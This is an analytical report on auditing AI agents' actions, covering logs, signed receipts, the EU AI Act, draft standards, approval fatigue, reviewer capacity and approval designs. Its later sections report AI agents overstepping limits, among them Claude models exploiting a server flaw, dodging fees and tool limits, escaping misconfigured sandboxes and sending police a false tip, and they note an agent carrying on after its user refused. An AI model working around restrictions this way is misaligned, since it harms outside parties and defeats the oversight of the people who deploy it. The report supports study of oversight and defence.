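| What it can contain | The proposed action, the approver and the prompt they saw | The request that arrived and its result |
| Who could falsify it | The agent or its operator, unless another team controls the system | The service, or someone who has stolen its key |
| Main gap | Actions that bypass the recording system | Services that do not issue receipts |
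| Evidence of human approval | Direct, if the record is independent | Indirect, through the permission token |

Figuera puts adoption among receiving services at zero and admits that they have no reason to issue receipts yet. An agent could also avoid leaving receipts by using services that don't issue them. The public log proves that each receipt it returns is genuine, but an operator could return only ten of twenty receipts. Receipts written by somebody else can therefore be incomplete, like the agent's own log, though the agent no longer controls which entries are missing.

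Figuera compared Sello with seven other receipt formats and credited none of them with having the receiving service sign. This seems harsh on Signet, which Figuera describes as letting a server sign its responses with its own key. In most of the other formats, signing happens on the side of the agent or its operator.

Zhao and Figuera also mean different things by independence. Zhao counts the firm's mail gateway and authorization server as independent because separate teams run them. That is enough for a manager checking on the agent's team, but less convincing to a client suing the firm, which controls all three logs. Figuera assumes that the whole company may be dishonest and so counts only outsiders' records.

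The model's developer is one possible outsider. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls and found that all of them matched the outside log exactly. Developers that keep traffic as a condition of access to their strongest models could therefore help settle a dispute until they delete the data. Their copies would show the model's request, but not whether Alvarez approved it or whether the email was sent.

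### Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires records and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, a category based on a system's purpose rather than its model's capability. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after sale, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

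These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

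Article 12 leaves most of Zhao's questions open. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The Act doesn't require a second writer, and neither article contains a general rule that a person must approve each action. The Act comes closest to requiring a named approver for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12* explains that these logs must identify the people who took part in verifying the result.

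A log of confirmations would also be poor evidence of compliance with Article 14, because it could show that somebody clicked but not that the person understood the system or was alert to its mistakes.

Figuera notes that Article 26 obliges organisations using high-risk systems to keep logs for six months. If a dispute over a March email began the following January, a firm might already have lawfully deleted the evidence. The email agent in Zhao's example would probably not count as high-risk anyway, so for many office agents the contract between a firm and its customers will matter more than the Act.

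### Draft standards

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, but the most relevant ones were still drafts in September 2026. One was the Internet Engineering Task Force's first working-group draft of an AI Identity Management System (AIMS). It states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. The draft creates no legal duty and leaves policy to each organisation.

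The seven minimum audit fields in AIMS include the action requested but omit the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum and still be useless for checking P-7. Zhao proposes adding those details and tying each approval to them.

Zhao commented on two open drafts from NIST, the US standards agency. The July draft offers templates for documenting AI datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined place to describe an approval step. The August draft concerns how to evaluate AI systems. Zhao's comments included a request to document what determines whether an action proposed by a model takes effect.

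The standards closest to Article 12 were further along. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao could not read either standard, and they may resolve some of the objections.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *Singapore Consensus* companion report on agents, find that regulators in several countries are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Comprehensiveness is the difficult requirement. A company can show that nobody has rewritten its log by having an outsider hold earlier hashes from it, but to show that nothing is missing, it needs someone else's records of the actions themselves. Zhao proposes that each organisation choose a second log writer for each important class of action and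 routinely compare the two sets of records.

### The privacy cost

A full log of an office agent's work could contain clients' documents, employees' messages and the names of everyone who approved anything. Bengio and colleagues warn that logs become targets for attackers because they can hold sensitive inputs, and that organisations need to secure them separately. If a second writer also keeps a log, organisations have another copy to protect. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the outside log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although they calculated that 1.08 times would have been enough.

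The simplest protection is to collect less. An auditor checking P-7 needs the recipient, the time, the grant and the attachment's hash, but not the attachment itself. The drawback is that if the firm later wants to know what was in the file sent to the press, nobody can recover the file from its hash. The hash can only confirm that a surviving copy is the right one.

Encryption keeps more information available while limiting who can read it. Sello encrypts each receipt for the agent's owner, but its public log still shows which service signed the receipt, and anyone who obtains the permission token can find all the receipts linked to that token. An owner who loses the decryption key can no longer read any past receipts.

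The Flight Recorder can encrypt each event under its own key, so a firm could let an auditor read three events out of 1,000 without revealing the rest. This protection depends on the firm being able to choose what it hands over. The keys for each batch of events all come from a single batch key, so a court that compelled the firm to surrender that key could read the whole batch.

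## Whether human approval works as a check

Suppose Alvarez, the user in Zhao's email example, had approved every email in March through the authorization server without reading any of them. Complete logs would support the firm's claim, but the firm's clients would be little safer than if the agent had needed no approval, because approval protects them only if Alvarez would have noticed a bad email.

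### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. Agents' requests for approval make both mistakes more likely because they often include a fluent explanation of why the action makes sense.

After dozens of harmless requests, users start clicking "approve" by reflex, even when a request is harmful. Asking less often may reduce this approval fatigue, but automation bias can affect even the first request of the day.

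Both problems predate AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research showing that few people pay attention to the permission screens that appear when they install software. It adds that agents make it harder to decide whether to approve an action, because the information needed to judge it may be elsewhere in the workflow. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

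### What users approve

The overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of how carefully users review an agent's requests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful, a user who approves everything has an acceptance rate of 100 per cent, and a user who refuses only the ten harmful ones has a rate of 99 per cent. The share of harmful requests that users refuse is a much better measure.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment comparing three permission designs for agents that tried to do more than their task required. In one, participants wrote rules in advance and could tell the agent to ask them about certain actions. In another, people decided on requests as they came up. The advance rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, but only the difference from case-by-case approval was statistically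 reliable.

Most of the overreaching actions that agents carried out under the advance rules had a person's consent. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. These counts don't give an acceptance rate, because they leave out the requests that participants refused.

Participants who wrote rules also saw fewer prompts about overreach than the others and approved more of those actions. People may therefore not decide carefully even if an agent asks them less often. The higher approval could partly be a selection effect, though, because participants who strongly opposed an action may have ruled it out in advance, leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts.

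Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because users had turned on a mode that allows everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. These figures can't show how often approval works, since people rarely report a bad action that they stopped.

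Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. According to the study, repeated approval shouldn't be taken as a sign of growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

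### Testing the approvers

An organisation can measure whether its approvers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy states. It recommends recording how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen showed them its consequences. The organisation can also plant incorrect proposals among the real ones, count how many the approvers catch, and block any they approve before it takes effect.

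Suppose a company plants 20 errors among the payments its team reviews, and the team approves 14 of them. The company would then know that the team probably misses most errors of that kind, even if its log of 5,000 approved payments looked perfect. Such a test would be better evidence than the log of whether the company complies with Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who has stopped asking questions is probably no longer checking the work. It also recommends moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skill to recognise mistakes.

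### Seconds per action

Even an attentive reviewer can run out of time. If R reviewers each have T seconds a day to check N actions, then:

seconds per action = R × T / N

Suppose one person spends six hours a day (21,600 seconds) doing nothing but reviewing an agent's actions.

| Actions per day | Seconds for each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 216 |
| 1,000 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 |

If a proper check takes 30 seconds, this person can handle 720 actions a day. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would need 14 such reviewers, or would have to send people fewer requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, shows 84 per cent fewer prompts when it can act freely inside a sandbox. The same reduction would leave 1,600 requests a day, and one reviewer would have 13.5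 seconds for each, which is still too little. If the company sent the reviewer only the riskiest 2 per cent of actions, each would get 108 seconds.

Developers deal with far larger numbers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 85 working years of 1,800 hours each to review them.

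### Five approval designs

Approving each action works best when there are few actions and each one matters. The approver sees the exact details and can stop a mistake before it happens. But this design causes the most fatigue, and it can miss harm that builds up over many steps. An agent might book 40 flights, each within the price limit, and still overspend the travel budget. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

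When one approval covers a defined batch of actions, the approver reads the whole plan and can notice that its steps add up to something unwanted. Some agents already ask for approval of a plan instead of each step. But a vague plan permits actions the approver never considered, and a separate system has to block anything outside the batch. Settings that always allow a type of action also reduce prompts, but they gradually widen what an agent may do without anyone reviewing all the permissions together.

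A company can instead ask for approval only above a certain risk level. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The system sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. This lets reviewers focus on serious decisions, but nobody reviews a dangerous action that the system classifies as low-risk.

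A sandbox has a similar weakness, because it works only if it is properly isolated. In four incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and they were online.

Automated review can keep up with any of the volumes in the table. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated review misses anything it doesn't recognise or doesn't receive. For example, Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts, so the company did not find the fourth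 incident, from January, until August.

Two-person approval guards against one careless or dishonest approver, though none of the studies above tested it. If each person catches half of the harmful actions and they judge independently, together they miss only a quarter. If the second person relaxes after seeing that a colleague has approved, the pair might still miss nearly half, so the second approver shouldn't see the first one's decision. Requiring two approvals also doubles the work, so it makes sense mainly for rare, very serious actions.

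Each design also leaves different evidence behind, assuming that the records are complete and independent.

| Design | What the record would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | A person approved these exact details | Whether the person understood them |
| Defined batch | A person approved the plan and the actions matched it | Whether the person considered every step |
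| Above a risk level | A person approved the high-risk actions and a rule allowed the rest | Whether the rule sorted them correctly |
| Automated review | A system checked the actions and a person received the alerts | What the system missed |
| Two people | Two people approved the same details | Whether they judged independently |

Only the first and last would show that a person had approved each action, and these two also take the most human time.

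### Anthropic's report of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

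The models were often doing ordinary work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after failing to reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis. Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given.

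The Philadelphia case began with an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. At 11:27 pm on Saturday 18 July, the model submitted a message claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website gave no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but police could still have wasted time on the tip.

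In one case, a single approval covered a loosely defined batch. In another, reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. There is no sign that anyone approved the submissions. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

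Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. According to the police, the company told them on 7 October, nine days later, although Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". It then found the message in its own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police had therefore held an independent record of the model's action since July, but the model had left the name and contact fields empty, and nobody was comparing the police's records with Anthropic's.

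Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline, stopped others, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models. In Anthropic's tests, new tooling blocked all the described cases, which is encouraging but weaker evidence about cases the company hasn't seen. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic believes that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures.

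Requiring approval only for actions above a set risk level would have suited the Philadelphia test best. Nobody can reliably take back a message to the police, so a rule could have held every form submission until a person had reviewed it. Requiring approval for every action might also have caught the police tip, but a test running across random websites late on a Saturday night would have either waited hours for approval or worn out whoever was on duty. The test probably didn't need to submit real forms, so a rule blocking submissions would have been even simpler.

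The other cases call for different designs. Automated review would have suited the university server better, because it can block a command immediately, and a tired approver might not recognise what the command does. The database query would have been harder to catch, since it may have looked ordinary to someone who didn't know about the fee. A batch approval that listed the permitted data sources, with a separate system enforcing the list, could have stopped it. Two-person approval would have been too slow for most of this work, but a second person reading the Philadelphia test's instructions might have noticed that the instructions didn't mention forms.
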